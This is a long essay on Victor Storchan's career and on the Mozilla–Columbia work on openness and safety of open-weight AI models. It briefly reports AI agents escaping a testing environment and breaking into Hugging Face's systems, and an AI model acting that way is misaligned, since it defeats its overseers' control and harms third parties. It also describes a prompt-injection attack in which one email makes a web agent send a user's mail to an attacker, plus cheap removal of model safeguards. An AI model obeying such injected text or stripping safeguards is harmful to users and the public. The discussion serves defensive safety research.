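# Victor Storchan: a career in industry AI and work on the governance of open models

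## Education, AI work in banking and first policy papers, to 2023

Victor Storchan is a machine-learning engineer who worked at Adobe, BNP Paribas and JP Morgan Chase before joining Mozilla.ai, the company Mozilla set up to build trustworthy open-source AI. Storchan also writes on AI policy for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a Paris think tank, and its journal, Le Grand Continent. Storchan is credited, along with many others, on two papers on open AI that came out of meetings held in 2024 by Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics.

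Those papers concern foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Open-source AI is a wider and more contested term for AI that its developer lets others use, study, change and share. People disagree about which parts a developer must release for a model to qualify.

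### Education and posts

Storchan earned a degree in mathematics at the École normale supérieure in Lyon and a master's at Stanford University's Institute for Computational and Mathematical Engineering, according to the author page of the Groupe d'études géopolitiques. Storchan was also a teaching assistant at Stanford.

The biographical notes agree on Storchan's employers but not on his job titles. At Adobe, he was a software engineer according to the author page and a search engineer according to a 2023 speaker's note for Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economics conference. At BNP Paribas, he was a data scientist or a senior data scientist, depending on the note. His JP Morgan title is "Vice President of AI and Machine Learning" on the author page, "VP AI ML Lead Engineer" in the conference note, and "Senior Machine Learning Engineer" in the announcement of a November 2020 seminar,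 *A visa for the European dream* (2020). American banks use "vice president" as a mid-career grade, so all three titles may well describe the same kind of engineering job, and the first probably makes it sound grander than the others do.

The author page is also out of date, since it still lists JP Morgan as the current employer, while the conference note already lists Storchan as Lead Engineer at Mozilla.ai. None of the notes includes dates for Storchan's jobs, but the research papers place Storchan at JP Morgan by the summer of 2020 and in the bank's Palo Alto office in August 2021.

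The same author page lists Storchan's research interests as the scaling of AI in the financial industry and the explainability and robustness of algorithms. A model is explainable if its outputs come with reasons a person can check, and robust if it keeps working when its inputs change or someone tampers with them.

### Explaining models inside a bank

The *Victor Storchan* page on the bibliography site csauthors.net lists at least 12 papers from 2019 to 2025, counting some works twice because they appeared both as preprints and at conferences. The earliest is about using adversarial networks to produce extra training data for software that reads text from images. Most of the later papers up to 2021 are about finance.

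*Explainable Clustering and Application to Wealth Management Compliance* (2019) gives the fullest account of a problem inside the bank. Storchan and Naren Chittar, both at JP Morgan, wrote it with Enguerrand Horel and Kay Giesecke of Stanford. In wealth management, an account manager designs an investment strategy for each client, and a compliance team reviews accounts that do badly against their benchmarks. The team does this by hand, using a few criteria from earlier cases, and usually cannot give a general explanation of why it flagged one account and not another.

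A clustering algorithm could group the under-performing accounts that are similar on many measures at once, but it does not explain the groups, and a compliance team cannot rely on groups it does not understand. The researchers therefore take the group numbers from any clustering algorithm as labels, train a classifier to predict each account's group, and then explain the classifier.

For this they use the Single Feature Introduction Test (SFIT), which comes from an earlier paper. The test sets all the features of an account to zero and records the classifier's loss, a measure of its error. It then restores one feature and records the loss again. For each account in a held-out set it computes

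Δ = (1 − β) × (loss with no features) − (loss with one feature restored)

where β is a margin that makes it harder for uninformative features to pass by luck. If Δ is positive for significantly more than half of the accounts, the feature counts as significant, and the median of Δ measures its importance. The researchers run the test on one cluster at a time, so that each cluster gets its own list of features that set it apart.

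They first tried the method on nine synthetic datasets whose correct groups they knew. In two of these, only the first of two features separates the groups, and the test identified only that feature. They then used 71 financial ratios to sort 682 US companies into five clusters, and trained a neural network that put 88% of the held-out companies in the right cluster. As one would hope, the most important feature for the cluster of mainly telecommunications and technology firms was research and development spending relative to sales.

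The experiments used data on companies rather than client accounts because the bank's own data were too sensitive. They therefore do not show whether the explanations would satisfy the compliance team for whom the researchers designed them.

A second paper, *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (Chen and Storchan, 2021), was more guarded about explanation in general. Storchan wrote it with Jiahao Chen of JP Morgan AI Research in New York, and it reviewed the technical literature for a workshop on machine learning in finance. The legal background was that of the United States, where a 1974 law entitles customers to an explanation when a lender's decision harms their access to credit, and federal guidance on managing the risks of models dates from 2011, before deep learning spread. Regulators had begun to show interest in explainability tools, which raised the question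 of what those tools could deliver.

Chen and Storchan write that explaining an AI decision can mean different things. LIME and SHAP, two widely used tools, score how much each input counted towards a decision. They support a statement such as "without enough income, the applicant won't get the loan". An applicant may instead want to know what change would get the loan approved, which takes a different kind of tool. The right choice also depends on the data and the model. Studies comparing several tools, and the bank's internal research, found that the tools seldom agreed with each other. People, including experts, also tend to trust AI-generated explanations too much.

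The tools also have faults. Researchers have no agreed way to check that an explanation is correct. SHAP can split credit between correlated features, so an important factor can look minor because the data contain a near copy of it. Horel and colleagues count resistance to this problem among the advantages of SFIT, which looks at each feature in isolation. A firm can also produce almost any ranking of features it likes by changing how its model behaves on inputs that never occur in practice. Researchers call this "fairwashing". With enough explanations, outsiders can reconstruct a model that its owner meant to keep secret. In Chen and Storchan's example, which came from their own employer, credit-card applicants had worked out Chase's "5/24" rule by comparing which applications succeeded.

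Chen and Storchan conclude that a bank should establish who needs an explanation and why before choosing a tool. Their conclusion follows from the literature they review, but it is awkward for regulators, who would find a single standard much easier to enforce.

*Beyond Fairness Metrics* (2021), another joint paper from the same month, is similarly sceptical of tidy technical answers in ethics. It argues that fairness metrics, which are numerical tests of whether a model treats different groups alike, are often neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical AI in practice. It focuses instead on regulation, commercial pressure, data quality and how companies are organised. Storchan's bibliography also includes a November 2021 conference paper on fair and ethical AI in financial services.

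### Working back from prices to traders

Traders like to test a strategy in a simulated market before risking money in a real one. A multi-agent simulator fills such a market with software traders, whose orders determine prices. Each trader follows an archetype, a fixed type of behaviour such as buying whatever is rising. Choosing how many traders of each type to include is hard because market data often include only prices and volumes, not who traded or why. The right mix for an ordinary day may also be wrong for a day of panic like those at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

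In *Learning who is in the market from time series* (2021), Storchan and his co-authors, Svitlana Vyetrenko and Tucker Balch of JP Morgan AI Research, tried to infer the settings from the prices. Both co-authors specialise in market simulation, according to their biographies in a later paper, *Once Burned, Twice Shy* (2023).

The method starts with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into fake series of prices and volumes. The other, the discriminator, takes both fake and historical series and scores how likely each is to be real. As the generator improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler features of a real market. Both networks use self-attention, which lets them relate distant moments in a series. Training has converged when the discriminator's scores for real and fake series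 overlap around 0.5, meaning it can no longer distinguish them.

The researchers no longer need the generator at this point, but they keep using the discriminator. They run the simulator with some mix of traders, pass the resulting prices and volumes to the discriminator, and use its score to adjust the mix. An optimisation routine repeats this until the simulated market looks as real as possible. The best-scoring mix is their estimate of who is in the market. The discriminator replaces a hand-picked measure of how closely a simulation resembles history.

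The researchers tested how well the GAN imitated the historical data by comparing the discriminator's scores for generated and historical series. After 1,000 training iterations, a standard statistical test showed a clear difference between the two sets of scores. After 10,000 iterations, with a generator that took 100 random numbers as input, the test showed no significant difference (p = 0.40). The researchers inferred that the generated series follow the same distribution as the historical ones. This inference is too strong because the test compared scores, not the series themselves, and failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. A comparison with a simpler GAN is more persuasive. Adding self-attention made the scores less scattered and brought them closer to 0.5.

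The paper reports that its experiments show the method as a whole is effective. This is hard to establish on a real market, because nobody knows the true mix of traders to check an estimate against. The method can estimate settings for the trader archetypes already in the simulator, but it cannot discover missing ones. Vyetrenko and Balch later worked on another way of calibrating simulators, in *Efficient Calibration of Multi-Agent Market Simulators from Time Series with Bayesian Optimization*. Storchan's bibliography contains no further work on the subject.

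By 2023 Storchan's research had moved to language models. *Transductive Learning for Textual Few-Shot Classification in API-based Embedding Models* (2023), another joint paper, covers how to sort texts into categories using only a few labelled examples. The method is for users who can reach a model only through an API, a channel for sending requests to someone else's software, and cannot see its weights. It is "transductive" because it classifies a whole batch of unlabelled texts together, using each to help classify the others. The paper's stated limitations include dependence on the quality of the providers' models and the difficulty of interpreting a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Advocates of open weights often stress both points, but the paper raises them only as limitations of the method and does not argue for openness.

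### A European visa and a research cloud

Storchan began writing about policy while still working in banking. On 13 July 2020 the Groupe d'études géopolitiques published *A visa for the European dream* (Levy and Storchan, 2020), a proposal he wrote with Antoine Levy, then a doctoral candidate in economics at MIT. The economist Philippe Aghion wrote the foreword. Three weeks earlier the Trump administration had sharply cut new American visas for skilled workers until the end of the year, and Brexit was adding to the uncertainty. Levy and Storchan saw a chance for the European Union to attract scientists, engineers and founders who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

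They proposed a renewable five-year work visa, valid throughout the EU, for researchers, innovative entrepreneurs and patent holders. The newcomers would pay no income tax for the first two years of their contracts, and the EU budget would cover the cost. They cited research finding that immigrant inventors in the United States contributed directly to a quarter of all patents between 1976 and 2012 and were 40% more productive than the average American inventor. These figures are good evidence that skilled immigrants benefit the country that receives them, but much weaker evidence that a visa and a tax break would bring such people to Europe. The tax break would also need the agreement of the member states.

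Levy and Storchan presented the plan that November at the seminar of the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, before a panel that included a European Commission official. One of the partners was Columbia University's European Institute, which is separate from the Institute of Global Politics, which later held the meetings on open AI.

The second proposal, of 11 October 2021, was about who gets to study disinformation. In *For a Decentralised Global Disinformation Research Cloud*, Savage, Sharma and colleagues (2021) argued that large-scale research takes massive computing power and access to data from online platforms, and that only the large technology companies have both and therefore shape what researchers study. The paper cited two recent incidents as evidence. Facebook had cut off New York University researchers who were examining political advertising on its platform, and it had given academics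 data on only about half of its users' interactions while claiming to share all of them.

Storchan's three co-authors were Saiph Savage, who directed the Civic AI Lab at Northeastern University, Ishan Sharma, a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, and Cristina Martinez Pinto, who had founded the PIT Policy Lab. Storchan signed as a Stanford alumnus and "AI engineer in financial industry", without naming the bank. The cloud they proposed would consist of a decentralised network of servers, a library of disinformation data, and a governance model for sharing both among universities, NGOs, governments and start-ups.

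Much of this design predated Storchan's involvement. In June 2021, Savage, Martínez Pinto and colleagues, who did not include Storchan, had asked the US Department of Defense to fund a one-year pilot with the same combination of data, computing power and shared governance, in *A National Cloud for Conducting Disinformation Research at Scale*. The October paper turned the American plan into a partnership between Europe, the United States and Latin America, and tied it to European projects such as Gaia-X, a Franco-German initiative for shared data infrastructure.

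Data are the weak point of the plan. The library would start with paid access to the APIs of Facebook, Twitter and media-monitoring firms such as Meltwater. The cloud would ease the shortage of computing power, but the platforms would still control much of what researchers could see, and the paper's own account of Facebook's missing data shows how serious that problem can be. Sharing data across the Atlantic was also difficult because the European Court of Justice had struck down Privacy Shield, the main arrangement for moving personal data from the EU to the United States.

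To protect privacy, the cloud would contain aggregated, anonymous data and admit only institutions and people approved by a governance team, so it would not be open in the ordinary sense either. Elsewhere, though, Savage and colleagues call for open-science groups such as BigScience and EleutherAI, which build language models in public, to have the means to audit technology independently. The call is a single sentence with two references, one of which is to an archaeological study of Eleutherai, a fortress in Greece. It is an early but slight sign of interest in open AI in a paper Storchan wrote with three other people.

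## Mozilla.ai and the first Columbia meeting on openness, 2023 to 2024

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched Mozilla.ai in March 2023 with an initial $30 million. According to its launch announcement, *Introducing Mozilla.ai* (2023), the company planned to build tools that would make generative AI safer and more transparent, and recommendation systems that would not misinform people or harm their well-being. Its first managing director was Moez Draief, a former academic and chief scientist in industry. In ITPro's *Inside Mozilla's mission to champion 'trustworthy' AI development*, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, presented the company as a counterweight to companies such as Microsoft and Google.

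Storchan had joined Mozilla.ai by the time of the 2023 speaker's note for Les Rencontres Économiques, which gives the job title as "Lead Engineer". By February 2024 the title was "Lead AI/ ML Research". The author note in Doan, Levy and Storchan (2025), *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI*, gives it as "AI Research Lead", a post Storchan had "recently held", so Storchan had left by 10 February 2025. The titles may reflect a move from engineering into research, or they may be loose descriptions of one job, as the JP Morgan titles probably were.

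John Dickerson, who became chief executive of Mozilla.ai in March 2025, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the company began as "more of a pure R&D lab". Its first commercial products were still to come that August, months after Storchan had left. None of the biographical notes describes what Storchan built there, and Storchan does not seem to have publicly explained the move from banking.

Mozilla's 2024 report *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, by Surman, Bdeir and three co-authors, also credits 18 contributors, including Storchan. It updates a 2020 white paper on giving people more control over AI and holding companies to account for harm, and adds that both goals depend on open source and a competitive market. Surman and colleagues complain that leading AI companies had stopped publishing papers and started selling access through APIs, though they concede that open source alone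 will not solve AI's problems. The report does not specify what Storchan contributed, so it is better evidence of Mozilla's position than of Storchan's.

### The meeting of February 2024

On 29 February 2024 Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 people to discuss what "open" should mean for AI. The participant list in Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) includes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, Stella Biderman of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group. Mozilla stressed how much their views differed, but nobody on the list worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the best-known sellers of closed models, and one of Mozilla's aims was "unifying the openness community". The participants already saw value in openness, so any common ground they found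 would be weak evidence that it could persuade anyone else.

A subgroup wrote a background document, and the participants then met in person for a workshop on a framework for openness. They were not trying to define open-source AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Exploring openness in AI*. The initiative, which approves open-source software licences, was already writing its own definition.

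The resulting paper, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, by Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), came out in May. Storchan is the third of its 16 authors. Adrien Basdevant is a technology lawyer, listed with Mozilla and the firm Entropy Law, and Camille François was at Columbia. Their co-authors include Surman, Ayah Bdeir and Nik Marda of Mozilla, LeCun of Meta, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, Brian Behlendorf of the Linux Foundation and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative.

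The paper has no statement of who wrote what, but its authors' names are in three separate alphabetical groups, the first being Basdevant, François and Storchan. Names are often ordered this way to set the main writers apart, so Storchan probably did more of the work than most. Storchan's affiliation in the paper is Mozilla.ai, and none of Storchan's biographies mentions a post at Columbia.

Storchan also helped review an earlier summary of the discussion, published four weeks after the meeting. In that summary, *Technical Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, Marda (2024) recorded that participants wanted to look beyond models to things such as hardware and firmware. The May paper has a layer for both. Marda also listed guardrails, such as filters for harmful content, among the components of a model, alongside its code and weights. The May paper treats guardrails as a property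 of the whole system, which is important to its argument about safety.

### The parts of an AI system

"Open source" has a fairly settled meaning for ordinary software, where programmers can read the source code and change it. An AI model has no exact equivalent of source code. Some developers compare training to compiling a program, which would make the training data the source code. Others reply that people can adapt a model without seeing those data. Access to the data does not make a model easy to correct. If some of the data turn out to be fraudulent, developers have no simple way to remove what the model learned from them short of training it again.

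Basdevant and colleagues start from four tenets:

1. Anyone assessing openness should look at the whole system as well as the model.
2. Openness takes different forms, such as open data and open weights, and these need separate names.
3. People need to agree better on the benefits and risks of opening each part, and on how to do it.
4. Safety must be a core consideration, and it depends on where and how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

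The framework then divides a model into data, code and weights, which together form the model stack. The data include the huge text collections used at the start of training, smaller sets used to teach particular tasks, records of which answers people preferred, and the tests used to measure performance. The code prepares the data and trains, tests and runs the model. The weights include those of the finished model, any compressed or specialised versions, and checkpoints saved during training. Not every model has all of these components.

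The system stack adds the infrastructure beneath the model and the product on top of it. The infrastructure consists of chips, storage and the software that connects them to the model. The product includes the user interface, the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer adds to users' requests) and any logs of how people use it. The EU's AI Act similarly treats a model as only one component of an AI system.

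Documentation, safeguards and licensing can apply anywhere in the stack, so the framework treats them as attributes rather than a separate layer. A developer may, for instance, publish code under a standard open-source licence but weights under a custom one that bans some uses. Data licences are often missing. Basdevant and colleagues cite research finding that over 70% of the licences for popular datasets on the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face were "Unspecified".

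OLMo, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released in February 2024, is a useful, though flattering, example. The institute published the full training datasets, so outsiders can search them for bias or hate speech, and the training and evaluation code, so they can retrain the model on other data and rerun the tests. The first models had 1 billion and 7 billion weights. The institute also released more than 500 checkpoints, so researchers can study how a model changes as it learns, and training logs, which are a form of documentation.

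Users have to supply most of the system stack themselves. They need to find chips to retrain OLMo, and to turn it into a chatbot they have to add an interface, a system prompt and perhaps a content filter. A full assessment would also cover licensing and safeguards, but Basdevant and colleagues mention neither in their summary of OLMo.

If the institute had published only the final weights, OLMo would still be an open-weight model that people could download, run and adapt. But they could not check what it had learned from or repeat its training. The framework is most useful for telling these two cases apart, because headlines and company announcements tend to call both "open".

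### Gradients, scores and thresholds

Basdevant and colleagues sort earlier attempts to define openness into three groups, which Marda had already set out in March. Some place models on a gradient. Irene Solaiman's 2023 gradient has six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, with API access and downloadable models in between. Others give each model a score. A team at Radboud University in the Netherlands judged chatbot models on 13 criteria, and Stanford researchers built an index of 100 indicators of transparency. The rest are binary definitions, which set a threshold and count everything below it as closed. Under the Open Source Initiative's draft, for example, a system was open source only if people were free to use, study, modify and share it.

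The sorting is rough. The binary group includes OLMo, which is a family of models, not a definition, and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which has three classes and looks more like a gradient.

A score lets a buyer compare models quickly, but good documentation can raise a model's score enough to hide the absence of any training data. EleutherAI objected to the Stanford index, arguing that scoring can turn transparency into a goal in itself when it should be a means to something else, such as accountability. A threshold is cruder, but it is the only one of the three approaches that gives a regulator a clear rule to enforce.

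Basdevant and colleagues deliberately left the Columbia framework without a threshold for calling a model open. This probably made agreement possible. In July 2023 the Open Source Initiative had declared that the licence for Meta's Llama 2 was not open source, and less than a year later the initiative's director and Meta's chief AI scientist signed the same paper. The drawback is that a company can publish only a model's weights and still call the model open without contradicting the framework. Basdevant and colleagues expected others to supply the rules. An appendix maps the 17 items of the Model Openness Framework onto their diagram, and the Open Source Initiative's draft took 11 components from the same list and attached licence conditions to them.

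A more serious weakness is that the framework treats benefits and risks unevenly. For nearly every component, the paper explains what more openness could achieve, from cheaper fine-tuning to better audits. It has no matching account of what could go wrong, although the third tenet calls for agreement on risks as well as benefits. For example, it does not compare the dangers of publishing checkpoints with those of publishing training data.

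### Marginal risk

On risk, Basdevant and colleagues mainly summarise a method from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a February 2024 paper by Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. Storchan, Kapoor and Maffulli co-wrote both papers, but the earlier one has 25 authors, so Storchan's contribution to the method is hard to judge. The method measures marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model openly adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already make possible. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI gives web search as an example of existing technology. If a dangerous recipe is already easy to find online, a model that repeats it adds little risk.

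The method has six steps. Fraudulent emails make a simple illustration.

1. Specify the threat. Who would use the model to write the emails, and whom would they target?
2. Assess the existing risk. How much of this fraud happens already, without open models?
3. Assess the existing defences, such as spam filters and bank checks.
4. Look for evidence of the marginal risk. Does releasing the weights lead to more fraud, or more convincing fraud?
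5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that extra risk. Would the same filters still work?
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answers.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues examined earlier studies of the dangers of open models and often found the evidence lacking. This is a fair criticism of anyone who blames open models for harms that long predate them. But it does not show that the marginal risk is small, because the evidence may be missing only because nobody has looked for it.

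The choice of baseline also matters because each new open model becomes part of the "existing technology" against which people judge the next one. Risk could therefore grow a lot over a series of releases even if each one adds little. Developers cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so an assessment that proves too optimistic is hard to correct.

In the fourth tenet, Basdevant and colleagues argue that nobody can judge safety from a model alone, because a model lacks the context to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same paragraph might be a phishing email or part of a training course on phishing. This is a good reason to put safeguards in the surrounding system, but someone who downloads the weights can build a system without any. They report in the appendix that a malicious actor can undo a model's safety training with very cheap additional training,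 and they list the removal of guardrails among the unresolved questions. Looking at the whole system therefore helps most with accidents and careless developers. It helps much less with people who intend harm, who are the main worry of those who would restrict open weights. Basdevant and colleagues hoped to go further into safety in later work, and the second Columbia meeting, in November 2024, covered the subject.

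### Who can use an open model?

In October 2025, two researchers at McGill University raised a different objection. Paris and Rismani (2025) argue in *When Openness Fails* that most assessments of openness consider only what a developer releases and on what terms. They distinguish these properties of a release from the actions it allows, such as modifying the model, and from the effects people hope for, such as independence from large companies. They call it a failure of openness when a licence lets anyone modify a model but almost nobody has the computing power to do so.

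They borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as the result of how people, machines and institutions interact, not just of broken parts. In their invented example, an organisation releases a language model for a minority dialect, hoping that speakers will adapt it to their own needs. The release includes weights, code, training data and a permissive licence, so it would do very well on most checklists.

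The plan can still fail if the speakers lack money or technical skills, or face restrictive rules on their digital infrastructure. They may not know what "open source" means, and so never realise that they can download and change the model. Someone else may own the training data and refuse to publish later versions. Local institutions may get the model working but be unable to maintain it without constant help from the organisation that built it. Paris and Rismani conclude that assessors should ask, before release, who will use a model and under what conditions, and whether those people can keep using it.

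They cite the Columbia framework only for the point that AI models differ from ordinary software, and do not single it out for criticism. Part of their criticism does not apply to it, because its system stack includes infrastructure, and Basdevant and colleagues warn that the price of chips can keep people from adapting even an open model. But the framework is still an inventory of what a developer could release. It leaves out the users, so it would describe the dialect model the same way whether a thousand people adapted it or none did.

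Paris and Rismani's alternative would be hard to apply. They rely on a single imaginary case and offer no way to measure the conditions they describe. Under their approach, the same model might be open for a university and closed for a village school, which may well be true but is difficult to write into a law or a licence. A public body funding an open model would want both a checklist of parts and a study of likely users, because they provide different information.

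François and other co-authors have since published a version of the framework in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. The Living Library's *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence* carries an extract, which again avoids a definitive list of requirements. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* defends this choice on the ground that developers and regulators need a shared vocabulary to weigh each case separately. Neither page names Storchan.

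In *Openness as Antidote* (2026), Columbia IGP made its own case for the framework after an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents left their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could not work out what had happened using closed American models, and used a Chinese open-weight model to help analyse and contain the intrusion. Dozens of technology companies then signed an open letter urging the US government not to rush to restrict open models. The institute argues that policymakers need more precise terms than "open" and "closed", and should consider a model's safeguards and setting as well as the model itself when judging safety.

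The incident is good evidence that downloadable weights can help defenders. It is weaker evidence for the framework's finer distinctions, since Hugging Face apparently needed a model it could use freely, not the data or code behind it. The institute also does not respond to Paris and Rismani. The incident tends to support them, because Hugging Face has many AI engineers and few other victims of a break-in could have used the same weights so effectively.

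## The second Columbia meeting, on the safety of open models, 2024 to 2025

On 19 November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics held their second meeting on open AI, this time in San Francisco and with a focus on safety. According to Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety*, more than 45 people took part. A working group had spent the previous six weeks preparing a 40-page background document, which set the day's topics. The French government co-sponsored the meeting as an official event leading up to the AI Action Summit, which France was to host in February 2025. The French minister for AI gave the closing remarks.

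The group was wider than in February and included Will Hawkins of Google DeepMind, Marie Pellat of the French developer Mistral, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who had written about the military use of foundation models. The list of participants still had nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Five tracks and a map of tools

Storchan and 19 others signed the proceedings, which came out in June 2025 and follow the meeting's five tracks: what current definitions of safety leave out, safety tools for people who build with open models, the future of content filters, the risks of AI agents, and ways for the public to shape safety systems. Each track became a priority in the group's research agenda.

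The group felt that the debate about open models had focused on malicious users and neglected well-meaning developers who deploy a system badly, so it concentrated on developers who build products with existing models. It covered accidents and simple misuse by people without much skill, but not attacks by experienced adversaries. It also left out nearly everything that happens before a model's weights exist, except keeping images of child sexual abuse out of training data.

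The map of safeguards is a set of tables covering five kinds of harm: child abuse, harmful content, discrimination, leaks of private information, and basic attacks on the model. For each, the group looked for tools to supply data, tune the model, filter its inputs and outputs, test it, and monitor it after release.

The table on discrimination lists no tools for tuning, filtering or monitoring. For child safety, the group found no open benchmark, and existing filters mostly compare images with databases of known abuse material, so they miss new or AI-generated images. Better tools are hard to build because the law restricts who may hold such images. For harmful content, there are so many benchmarks that developers have no common standard.

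Inclusion on the map does not mean that the group recommends a tool. The group cited research showing that many tools in a similar catalogue, kept by the OECD, relied on faulty or discredited methods.

Agents, which take actions such as booking travel or changing code, need a different kind of check. In one of the group's examples, a banking agent makes three transfers of $9,999 at 3 a.m., avoiding the alarm that a single $30,000 transfer would set off. Each transfer looks harmless on its own, so a safeguard has to examine the whole sequence.

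Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author, found that a single email could make Proxy, a web agent from the company Convergence, summarise a user's emails and send them to the attacker. OpenAI's Operator asked users to confirm important actions and to watch it on sensitive sites, which made it safer but less autonomous.

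The group reports that its recommendations informed the Paris summit. A more concrete result is ROOST, an initiative that Columbia and Mozilla launched after the meeting to build open-source safety tools, including some that detect child abuse material.

### How a content filter works

The group spent the most effort on content filters. A filter is usually a second, smaller model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. An input filter first compares the user's message with a policy that lists what the application does not allow. If the message passes, the main model writes an answer, and an output filter checks it before the user sees it. Llama Guard, a family of filters from Meta, looks for content in categories such as violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy.

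Many filters let the developer set the confidence threshold for blocking content. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 messages are harmful, and that a filter catches 90% of them but also blocks 5% of the harmless ones. It will block 90 harmful messages and 495 harmless ones. Raising the threshold would spare some of the 495, but more harmful messages would get through than the ten the filter already misses.

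The mistakes affect some groups more than others. Early versions of Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, gave higher scores to comments containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay" because those words often appeared in abusive comments in the training data. Researchers later found that the API also scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages.

Many languages have no good filter. The group compared 20 filters and found that 13 worked only in English and only one could handle images. A filter trained on isolated passages may also do badly on conversations. Larger filters tend to be more accurate but slow the product down, so a developer might run a small one on live traffic and use a large one to clean data.

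### Openness as a safety measure

The group's central claim is that openness can improve safety. Outsiders can audit open models and filters, and many organisations can fix problems without waiting for one company to act. Communities can also set rules that suit their own language and culture.

The group's last and most distinctive argument is that no model can be safe for everyone, since a school and a hospital face different harms and tolerate different risks. People in one region could write examples of good answers and retrain an open model on them. A developer could adapt a filter to a new policy with a few hundred examples. Customers of a closed model have much less say over its rules.

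The point about auditing is also right, but easy to overstate, because outsiders found Perspective's problem with German by testing a service whose weights they could not download. Open weights also let researchers look inside a model and repeat their tests on a copy that nobody can change without their knowledge.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite the proceedings in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* to support both outside scrutiny and decentralised governance. Their framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They add that scrutiny helps only if people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find. Decentralisation also has a drawback, since a fix to an open model reaches only the users who choose to install it, whereas the provider of a closed model can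 fix a flaw for every user at once.

### Removing the protections

The main objection to the group's claim is that anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its protections. A user can run the model without the content filter, or retrain it to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. The first Columbia paper had raised this objection and left it unresolved.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed attempts to make such retraining harder. Inventors often report that these defences withstand retraining on thousands or even tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked the defences, the best lasted only several hundred training steps or so, each a small adjustment to the weights. Even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

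Casper and colleagues report that people have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *Guardrails Under Test*, from CTC at West Point, reports that its pilot benchmark found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered to stop refusing requests.

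The proceedings address this objection mainly through their choice of scope. The group's answer is a good one for developers such as a company that builds a homework helper. The company wants to keep its filter, so it hardly matters that someone else could remove it. The filter also protects against a common accident, because it keeps working when retraining on harmless data unintentionally weakens the model's refusals.

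The map offers much less against people who want to do harm, though it does include a method for training models to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues, who drew on the proceedings for their own classification of safeguards, credit them with covering tamper-resistant training and the curation of training data. But they say three subjects are missing: tests that deliberately try to strip out a model's safeguards, release in stages, and ways of tracing modified models. A developer who relied on the proceedings alone could publish a model without learning how it behaves once its safeguards are gone. Kevin Klyman of Stanford signed both papers, so they do not come from opposing groups.

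Tampering tests have since become more prominent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes tests for worst-case misuse, with deliberate retraining, among its priorities for open-weight models. These tests also matter more now because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), major open releases since January 2025 have narrowed the gap with the leading closed models.

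### Can developers leave the danger out?

The most promising research since the meeting concerns filtering data before training, a stage the group mostly left out. If a developer removes dangerous material at that point, the model should never learn it, and an attacker should have no dangerous knowledge to recover. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and others, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who attended both Columbia meetings. Filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, and the model then resisted thousands of steps of hostile retraining. The filtering used less than 1% of the training compute, but it also removed many harmless documents.

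The model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Another team found that its own version of filtering did not work on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) is more damaging. Researchers changed an unfiltered model's parameterisation, roughly the way its weights encode its behaviour. The change required few resources and gave the model the same apparent resistance as the filtered one. Two models can contain the same information and still respond to retraining at different speeds, so a slow attack does not prove that the dangerous knowledge is missing. The researchers conclude that, after accounting for this effect, filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering. Filtering could still reduce what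 a model knows at release, but it now looks much weaker as a defence against a determined attacker.

Few developers have reported using the other safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open models from 2025. The developers of six families reported curating training data for safety. Only the developer of gpt-oss reported a tampering test, and none reported a staged release. Developers may have done more than they documented.

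Z.AI mentioned none of the safeguards in the survey in its documentation for GLM-4.5, one of the ten. In 2026 the company released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, outside security partners tested the model first, then more people gained access, and the company published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems and decide against publishing the weights, but it does nothing once they are published.

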